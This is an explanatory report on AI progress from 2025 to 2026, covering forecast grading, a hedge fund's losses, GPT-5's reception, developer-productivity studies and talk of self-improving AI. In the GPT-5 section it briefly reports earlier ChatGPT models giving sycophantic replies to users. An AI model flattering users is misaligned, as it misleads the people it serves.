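In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, and they concluded that the overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's. By July 2026, with more data, they thought it was closer to 75%.

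| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The time-horizon result depends on which forecast is used for comparison. The graph the authors originally shared contained an error and showed faster growth than their model implied. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph predicted. They also found that AI was speeding up programmers less than the scenario assumed, mainly because they had overestimated the initial effect. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, such as assistants that could order a meal but struggled to find regular users.

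The authors graded their own predictions, but they didn't use the most favorable method. Averaging over individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by type, would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84% in February. They reported the lower, grouped figure because they thought it was a better indicator.

Slower progress would both delay and lengthen the scenario's rapid takeoff, which began about 21 months after publication and lasted most of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months becomes 32, so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and run to mid-2029. At 75%, it would start in the second half of 2027 and finish around the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they moved the February range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

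By November the authors thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, although nine months earlier they had marked it as behind. Some of the change may be real acceleration, but some must come from replacing their own guesses with METR's estimate from inside one company. If both grades are roughly right, AI started speeding up research before the other measures had caught up with the scenario.

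### A fund built on the forecast

Aschenbrenner used his forecast to invest. He launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, in November 2024 with just over $100 million, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026). It bought suppliers of the AI boom, such as memory-chip makers, data-centre operators and power companies, and later bet against software firms that he thought AI would damage. It had over $4 billion at the start of 2026 and about ten times as much by June.

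The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026, then lost 67% in July. NDTV Profit reports, from published excerpts of a later letter to investors, that for every $100 of its own money the fund held $160 of shares and had sold another $100 short, a bet that those shares would fall. Shares in two of its memory-chip companies, SK Hynix and Kioxia, dropped 55% to 65%, while some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. At that size, a 35% fall in the shares it owned and an 11% rise in those it had shorted would lose $67 of every $100. Lenders demanded their money, and the fund had to sell roughly $16 billion of stock in a single trade. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported leverage of about four to one, higher than the letter's figures imply.

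The fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, because $100 that grew to $539 and then lost 65% comes to about $189, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). But that is the return for someone who invested in January. Assets grew about tenfold in the first half, while returns alone would have multiplied them by 5.4, so nearly half of June's total was probably new money. Anyone who invested at the end of June had lost about two-thirds by the end of September.

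Stanciuc blamed the collapse on borrowing and a lack of diversification, and thought the idea behind the fund might well be right. The loss is weak evidence about AI progress, because share prices also depend on what other investors already expect and on which companies end up with the profits. Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund "should never have been at risk", although he thought even a well-managed fund would have lost at least half in July. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund has since stopped borrowing and short selling and is looking for an experienced chief risk officer. It still held a large position in options, which can magnify gains and losses without a loan.

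The letter, dated 24 November 2026, is 167 pages long and makes bolder predictions than the 2024 essay. It starts from the same calculation, in which chips and algorithms each contribute about threefold a year, and adds that AI is now speeding up progress in algorithms. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026) lists most of the dates it predicts.

| Date | Prediction |
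| --- | --- |
| June 2027 | Claude automates half of Anthropic's research and development |
| November 2027 | Claude automates 95% of it |
| Late 2027 | AI researchers surpass human ones, and robotics may have its "ChatGPT moment" |
| End of 2027 | OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $1 trillion in annualised revenue |
| 2028 | Full superintelligence, unless governments ban it |

In the letter, Aschenbrenner concedes that he assumed the curve behind the two automation dates rather than fitting it to data. The revenue forecast has a firmer basis. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Another 14 months of growth at that rate would bring it to about $1.2 trillion, Aschenbrenner's figure for Anthropic alone at the end of 2027. He thought that heavy regulation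 would reduce it to $420 billion. Most professional investors expect $120 billion to $200 billion.

The letter suggests that 50,000 business customers could pay for this by each spending $20 million a year, about what Aschenbrenner's own fund of 28 employees spends. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* calculates that if three of the largest hedge-fund groups spent three times as much per employee, the AI companies would earn only about $25 billion. Rivals could also force Anthropic to cut its prices.

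Aschenbrenner has a lot to gain if investors believe him. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, and his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He expects either his fund or the market to have "an extraordinary amount of egg on the face" within a year. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so outsiders will be able to check its revenue against his forecast, but they will have to rely largely on Anthropic's own figures for the share of research that Claude has automated.

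## Why was GPT-5 received as a disappointment?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four months after *AI 2027* appeared. Many people treated the launch as a test of whether AGI was close, and a good number concluded that it wasn't.

### What people were waiting for

The name alone set expectations very high, because each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used a far larger training run than the last. Some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* recounts the delays. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was stretching OpenAI's computing capacity. Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025, then postponed GPT-5 again in April and released o3 and o4-mini instead. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 probably began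 as an attempt at GPT-5.

OpenAI did nothing to lower expectations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Altman said that using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject, and the company described it as a significant step towards AGI, according to University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*

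### The launch

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT's paying users picked a model from a menu. GPT-5 came with a router, a program that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, how hard the request looks, whether it needs tools, and hints such as "think hard about this". Users who reach their usage limit get smaller versions of both models.

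The quality of GPT-5's answers depended heavily on which model the router chose. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5 set a new record on its index at the "high" reasoning setting but was close to GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning, at the "minimal" one. These settings are in the developer version, and ChatGPT's fast model was slightly different, but the gap was probably similar. Because the router malfunctioned at launch and ChatGPT didn't show which model had answered, people could ask a hard question, get an answer from the weaker model and reasonably conclude that GPT-5 was no better than what they'd had before.

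OpenAI also showed misleading performance graphs at the launch, and it removed GPT-4o, o3 and three other models from ChatGPT without notice. Complaints soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose workflows had broken, and others who missed GPT-4o as they might miss a friend. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering, and in its own tests the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Some of the people complaining probably missed the flattery.

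Three days after the launch, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return. He also raised the limits on reasoning and promised that ChatGPT would show which model was in use. He wrote that removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake. The backlash showed how attached people had become to a product with 700 million weekly users. It was poor evidence about the pace of AI progress, since a more capable model could have provoked the same anger.

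### What the tests showed

The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), with GPT-5 and o3 at their high settings.

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.6% | 88.9% | 46.4% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 26.3% | 15.8% | not given |
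| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 85.7% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| Customer service for an airline | 62.6% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| False claims on FActScore (lower is better) | 2.8% | 23.5% | 6.7% |

GPT-5 made about half as many errors as o3 on AIME and failed about a fifth fewer software tasks, but it did slightly worse than o3 on the airline test. It also made far fewer false claims than o3. However, GPT-4.1 already made few, and it did at least as well as GPT-5 on two similar tests. Much of GPT-5's improvement on false claims came from fixing a fault in o3.

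GPT-5's lead over competitors was small. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released two days earlier, had scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had left out 23 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they didn't run reliably on its computers. Counting all 23 as failures, which is harsh, would lower GPT-5's score to about 71.5%.

On ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of Chollet's puzzles, GPT-5 scored below Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reported scores of 9.9% for GPT-5 and about 16% for Grok 4, though Grok 4 cost $2 to $4 a puzzle and GPT-5 only 73 cents. OpenAI had promoted its ARC results heavily in December but did not mention the benchmark at the GPT-5 launch. GPT-5 still improved on the released o3, which had scored 6.5% at its high setting, according to ARC Prize. On the older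 ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5 scored 65.7%, below the 75.7% of the o3 demonstration in December. Anyone who remembered only the December headline would have thought that OpenAI had gone backwards, but the demonstration cost roughly 400 times as much per puzzle.

GPT-5 did best on price. According to OpenAI, it beat o3 while using 50% to 80% fewer output tokens. Developers paid $10 per million output tokens, a fifteenth of the price of GPT-4.5. These savings were a real advance, but not the kind people had been waiting for.

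### Compared with what?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

| Earlier OpenAI model | Released | Index score | GPT-5's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 |

By April 2025, o3 had delivered nearly nine-tenths of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so people who used o3 every day gained only roughly the last tenth from GPT-5. People who had used only GPT-4o, which scored about 129, could gain about 20 points if the router sent their question to the reasoning model.

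GPT-5's small improvement over o3 was roughly in line with the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, or 4.3 points over the 16 weeks between o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5 gained 2.9 points, and the 1.4-point shortfall is within the uncertainty in o3's score, which is about 1.5 points either way.

Comparing GPT-5's gain with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is harder, because GPT-3 fails nearly all the recent tests and the newer models score close to 100% on most of the old ones. Epoch AI picked tests that were prominent in each period and found large gains in both. This choice made large gains more likely, because Epoch looked for tests on which the earlier model had struggled. The time horizon is one of the few measures that cover all three models. On METR's original tasks, it grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to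 GPT-5.

The broken router doesn't fully explain the disappointment, because people who test models for a living weren't much more impressed than the public. The forecaster Peter Wildeford collected reactions from evaluators he trusted and judged GPT-5 an incremental improvement, in line with the benchmarks (*GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*). The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real improvement in mathematical work.

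### A smaller training run than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its predecessor. OpenAI has published no figures.

Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From around September 2024, the methods behind reasoning models made it worthwhile to spend much more on post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance of $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of ordinary post-training.

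OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks the company had too little time, too little compute for experiments and too little good training material. Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding, and bigger models are slower and more expensive to experiment on. Altman, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, gave a related reason. He said OpenAI was short of chips and could not have met the demand for another giant model.

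These estimates cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected the pattern to be temporary. By one estimate, companies could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

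### The sceptics and the reply

The Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Gary Marcus told the paper that GPT-5 had been the "central icon of the entire scaling approach to get to AGI", and that it hadn't worked. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, said people had expected to discover something totally new and had not. The University of Edinburgh article, published four days after the launch, suggested that by using a router, OpenAI might be admitting that language models could not improve much further.

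If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 was trained on less compute than GPT-4.5, then GPT-5 can't support Marcus's argument that more compute has stopped helping. GPT-4.5 was the better test of scaling, and it had improved on GPT-4o by about as much as expected from the scaling law.

Sceptics can answer that the lack of a much larger model is itself the evidence, since OpenAI had more than two years and billions of dollars and would have built one if it had been worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that keeping to the old pattern would have meant about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training. It also quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster". I think the sceptics are right that OpenAI had found a large pre-training run poor value in early 2025.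 But that doesn't mean AI was running out of ways to improve, because the company had switched to a method that was giving better returns.

Zvi gave the fullest reply to the pessimists. He agreed that OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped it, but thought people were wrongly treating the launch as a measure of progress in AI. In his view, they tried the fast model when the reasoning model mattered more, and they ignored everything OpenAI had released since GPT-4. One commentator he quotes suggested that the leap would have looked enormous if OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5". Zvi worried most that officials in Washington would conclude they could stop thinking about AGI. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* also blamed expectations for the story of a slowdown.

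Both camps could quote Altman. He said chatbots were "not going to get much better", but that AI models were still improving rapidly. Zvi took him to mean that models have little room to improve at casual conversation but plenty at coding and research, which fits the test results. In the same month, Altman also said that investors were overexcited about AI.

### A decade away, and an age of research

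The pessimism lasted into the autumn, and two of its best-known voices had helped to found OpenAI. In October Andrej Karpathy, who had also led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away. He argued that AI agents could not yet do the work of an employee, partly because they don't keep learning from experience. Sutskever's November prediction of a new age of research also came in an interview with Patel. Both still expected progress, but Karpathy rejected the idea that AGI was a year or two off, and Sutskever thought the next big gains would need new ideas as well as more chips.

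Their timing matched a real pause in measured progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose only from 150.0 in August to 150.3 in October, when the trend implied a gain of more than two points. Then Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 on 18 November, a week before Sutskever's interview came out, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 155.1 in December. By June 2026 the best score was 162.5. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page comparing the model with its rivals, listed the best score as 173 in November 2026. GPT-5 had ranked first of 136 models at its release and was by then 71st of 242. The best score had risen 23 points in 15 months, almost as much as in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

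On this evidence, AI progress had not hit a wall in August 2025, and it was wrong to claim that GPT-5 showed it had. ARC-AGI-2 is the clearest case. Two months before the launch, ARC Prize had found no system that scored above 9% and concluded that "we still need new ideas for AGI". The best score is now 96%. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, have risen less, from GPT-5's 25% to a best of 55%.

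The two autumn judgements are harder to assess. Sutskever could be right that new ideas mattered more than scale, but the companies don't disclose how much of their improvement came from either. Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs to about 2035, so a year of rising scores can't refute it. The scores also don't measure the problems he was complaining about, and METR's finding in November 2026 that models were still weak at tasks requiring judgement gives his view some support. But he assumed the remaining problems would take years of work, and the speed of the gains since then is a reason to put more weight on earlier dates than he did.

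## Has AI made people more productive?

Two reports about AI at work spread in the summer of 2025, while people were arguing about GPT-5. In July METR reported that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers in a careful experiment, though the group it studied was unusual. In August the press picked up a claim from an MIT project that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, but the small survey behind the claim doesn't support it. Larger studies since then show programmers producing more with AI, but most of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing software.

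### METR's randomised trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI saved time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, ran a trial with 96 Google engineers on one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The researchers chose the task in experiments like this, and METR wanted to know what happens when people do their own work.

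*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were ten years old and had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to build, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because the developers wrote their lists before the coin flip, they couldn't exaggerate AI's benefit by splitting one job into several.

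They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means AI saved time.

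| Source of the estimate | Change in task time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

At that rate, a two-hour task takes about two hours and 23 minutes. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is stronger evidence against a large speed-up for these developers than for a slowdown of any particular size. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and METR corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

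The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Many claims about AI's value rely on people's own estimates of how much faster they work, and this result is a good reason to distrust those claims.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI didn't have the unwritten knowledge of how things were done there. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

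Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

Outdated models and inexperience with Cursor probably don't explain the slowdown. The developers mostly used the best models of the time, and those already used to Cursor slowed down about as much as the others. But ten of the 21 explanations remained unclear, including the possibility that heavy users of AI had avoided the study, and the team warned that it had too little data to test each one properly.

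The team also warned against generalising. It thought AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up even these developers. Much of the coverage was less careful. Fortune presented the result as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient, although the study covered only 16 programmers.

### The trial that developers wouldn't finish

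METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
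| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results is clearly different from zero. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that some posts nevertheless reported an 18% productivity boost.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

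Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her four hours out of 20, or 20%. If she kept those four tasks out of the study, METR would measure no saving. METR thought this kind of selection probably made its figures understate the true speed-up. Measuring time was also a problem, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

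The refusals show that developers valued the tools, though perhaps partly because AI made the work less tiring. Some developers in the first trial said that working with AI took less effort, which could explain why people keep using a tool that doesn't save them time. In early 2026, technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to VibecodedThis in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. Those numbers deserve little weight, given how badly developers in the first trial misjudged their own productivity. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but by an unknown amount, which seems right.

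### Where the 95% came from

The MIT claim comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report from Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed over 300 public AI projects. They wrote that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return", but their own figures don't match that claim.

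| Stage reached | General tools such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell. Of all organisations, 40% never looked into a custom tool, another 40% looked into one but never ran a pilot, and only 15% ran a pilot that did not succeed. A quarter of all the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, as Wiblin (2026) explained in a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. The headline left out the column for general tools, where success was eight times as common.

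The definition of "success" also varied. In one place it meant that users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix defined it as use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and said the team had measured returns six months after the pilot. Wiblin calls this an extremely high bar, since a project that broke even would fail it. His criticism is fair for the six-month measurement, but a standard based on what executives remark in an interview could also be easy to meet.

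These percentages are based on very few organisations. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin suspects, it represents two or three organisations. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, a standard 95% confidence interval for three out of 52 would run from about 2% to 16%. Wiblin's 25% would be based on about ten organisations that had run pilots.

Challapally and colleagues found that workers at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, outside official projects, while only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. They also reported that some companies had saved millions of dollars on outsourced work, which is evidence against the idea that AI achieved nothing.

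The 95% figure spread for reasons that had little to do with the evidence. On 18 August, Fortune (2025) reported a sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees, two to three times the real numbers, and other outlets repeated the error. Reporters couldn't easily check, because the link to the report led to a form asking for personal details. Most people knew the report only as "the MIT study". *How “95%” escaped into the world*, which traced the claim, notes that MIT's was the only logo in the document. Wiblin adds that all four authors were working on AI agents, and that the report recommended agent systems, including NANDA, as the remedy.

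The mistake appears in the report itself, not just in the press coverage: the report describes a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Three days after its first story, Fortune (2025) wrote that investors had taken the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which wasn't quite what the research had found.

### Twice the pull requests at one company

The best evidence on what happens inside a company comes from a software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. He planned to measure output by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the codebase.

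He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the firm's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Not all of that is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The team thinks these methods understate the effect because they treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as a general change over time, not an effect of AI.

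Output changed very little when the order went out in June. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and it doubled only after about nine months of use. Employees gaming the target would have started then, probably by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The effect was 44% in code begun since 2022 but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older code. METR's developers were working on old code, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Spending on Claude Code, the firm's main AI coding tool, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, to $856 per developer a month. The firm did not limit this spending and had many new projects, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound, not an industry average.

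### Who reads the code?

Pull requests at the firm tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The firm coped mainly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable ones by the same developer, but they didn't need more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises a much larger study of 278,790 review conversations, which did find 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

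The share of code changes that the firm reversed did not rise, so quality had not suddenly collapsed. But that measure leaves out faults that take months to appear and code that nobody can maintain, which are the problems one would expect when fewer people read the code.

### From code to released software

A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the process further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which stores much of the world's software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

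| What they counted | Output after adopting AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A study that measured only lines of code would show a very large increase in productivity, while one that measured only software releases would show a 30% increase. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the release figure excludes agents that work alone because they can't release software directly.

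Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In its simplest form, with equal weight on AI's output X and human effort H, the standard formula becomes

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

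If X doubles and H stays at 1, output Y rises by only 21%. However large X gets, Y never rises by more than 26%. The equal weights are illustrative and don't come from the paper, but the example shows why more code doesn't help much when people still have to review, test and release it.

The extra releases may not have reached many people. The researchers tracked new programs on four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased on any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which may account for some of the benefit.

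### Company profits and jobs

Outside programming, the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from surveys. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Despite this rapid adoption, the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which is far above the 5% in the MIT claim.

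Most American firms aren't yet using AI. Adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). The count may miss employees who use their own accounts. Still, with about four-fifths of firms answering no, a large effect on national output would be surprising.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap suggests that employers may be giving AI some of the work they used to give beginners, but it doesn't show how much more the remaining staff produce.

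### How scores can rise while output barely moves

Some of the gap between benchmarks and output exists because real projects have stricter standards for finished work. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from the trial's own projects, but typically left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's style rules. Such work would pass an automatic test of the core function, but a project maintainer would send it back.

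Reliability also matters, especially to experts. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and prompting an AI and checking its answer takes c minutes. The answer is right with probability p, and if it is wrong, the person has to do the task by hand. The expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)T, so AI saves time only if p is greater than c/T.

Suppose that using AI on a task takes 20 minutes, whether or not the AI gets it right. A newcomer who would need two hours alone saves time on average if the AI is right more than 17% of the time. An expert who would need half an hour saves time only if it's right more than 67% of the time. If a better model is right 60% of the time instead of 40%, the newcomer saves another 24 minutes on average, but the expert is still slower than working alone. METR's time horizons are based on newcomers' times, so they can grow quickly before experts notice much benefit.

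Narayanan and Kapoor's point that organisations take time to change how they work applies here too. He and colleagues compare the delay at their firm to the one that followed when companies bought computers from the 1970s to the 1990s. Eastwood summarises Demirer's advice as making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages where work piles up. Some firms in these studies have barely started doing this. Others, like the one that handed most of its reviewing to AI, have changed their process before anyone knows how the change affects code quality.

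## Why did talk turn to self-improving AI in 2026?

In autumn 2025 Karpathy and Sutskever doubted that existing methods would soon produce an AI able to do a whole job. By summer 2026 AI companies were claiming that AI already did much of their own work. People began calling this "recursive self-improvement". Many use the phrase for any AI that speeds up the research behind better AI. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says no such system exists yet.

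### Coding agents and Mythos Preview

Coding agents, which run commands and act on the results by themselves, began to work unattended for longer. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of a company study of millions of interactions, reports that the length of Claude Code's autonomous work nearly doubled in three months. In January, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the figure for the whole company was between 70% and 90%. Elsewhere the share was far smaller. Microsoft had put its own at about 30% the previous spring, and a study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on GitHub.

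In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon of at least 16 hours was longer than METR could reliably measure. Anthropic says the model, in its first weeks, found over ten thousand serious security flaws in important software. Both amateurs and professionals could now see a model doing expert work on a larger scale than any team could.

Tests wore out faster too. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, observed that models were saturating within months tests that their designers had meant to stay hard for years. Two examples from September involve GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model:

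- ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles: the best score was about 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026. Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.
- FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems: the best score was about 5% in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

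The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the science test GPQA from its index because models had saturated it.

### How the companies count

The phrase reached a wide audience through Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) noted that it went viral just as Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. The figures below all come from the companies themselves and measure different things.

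| Company | Claim | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 75% | New code written by AI |
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines merged into production code that its records attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" |
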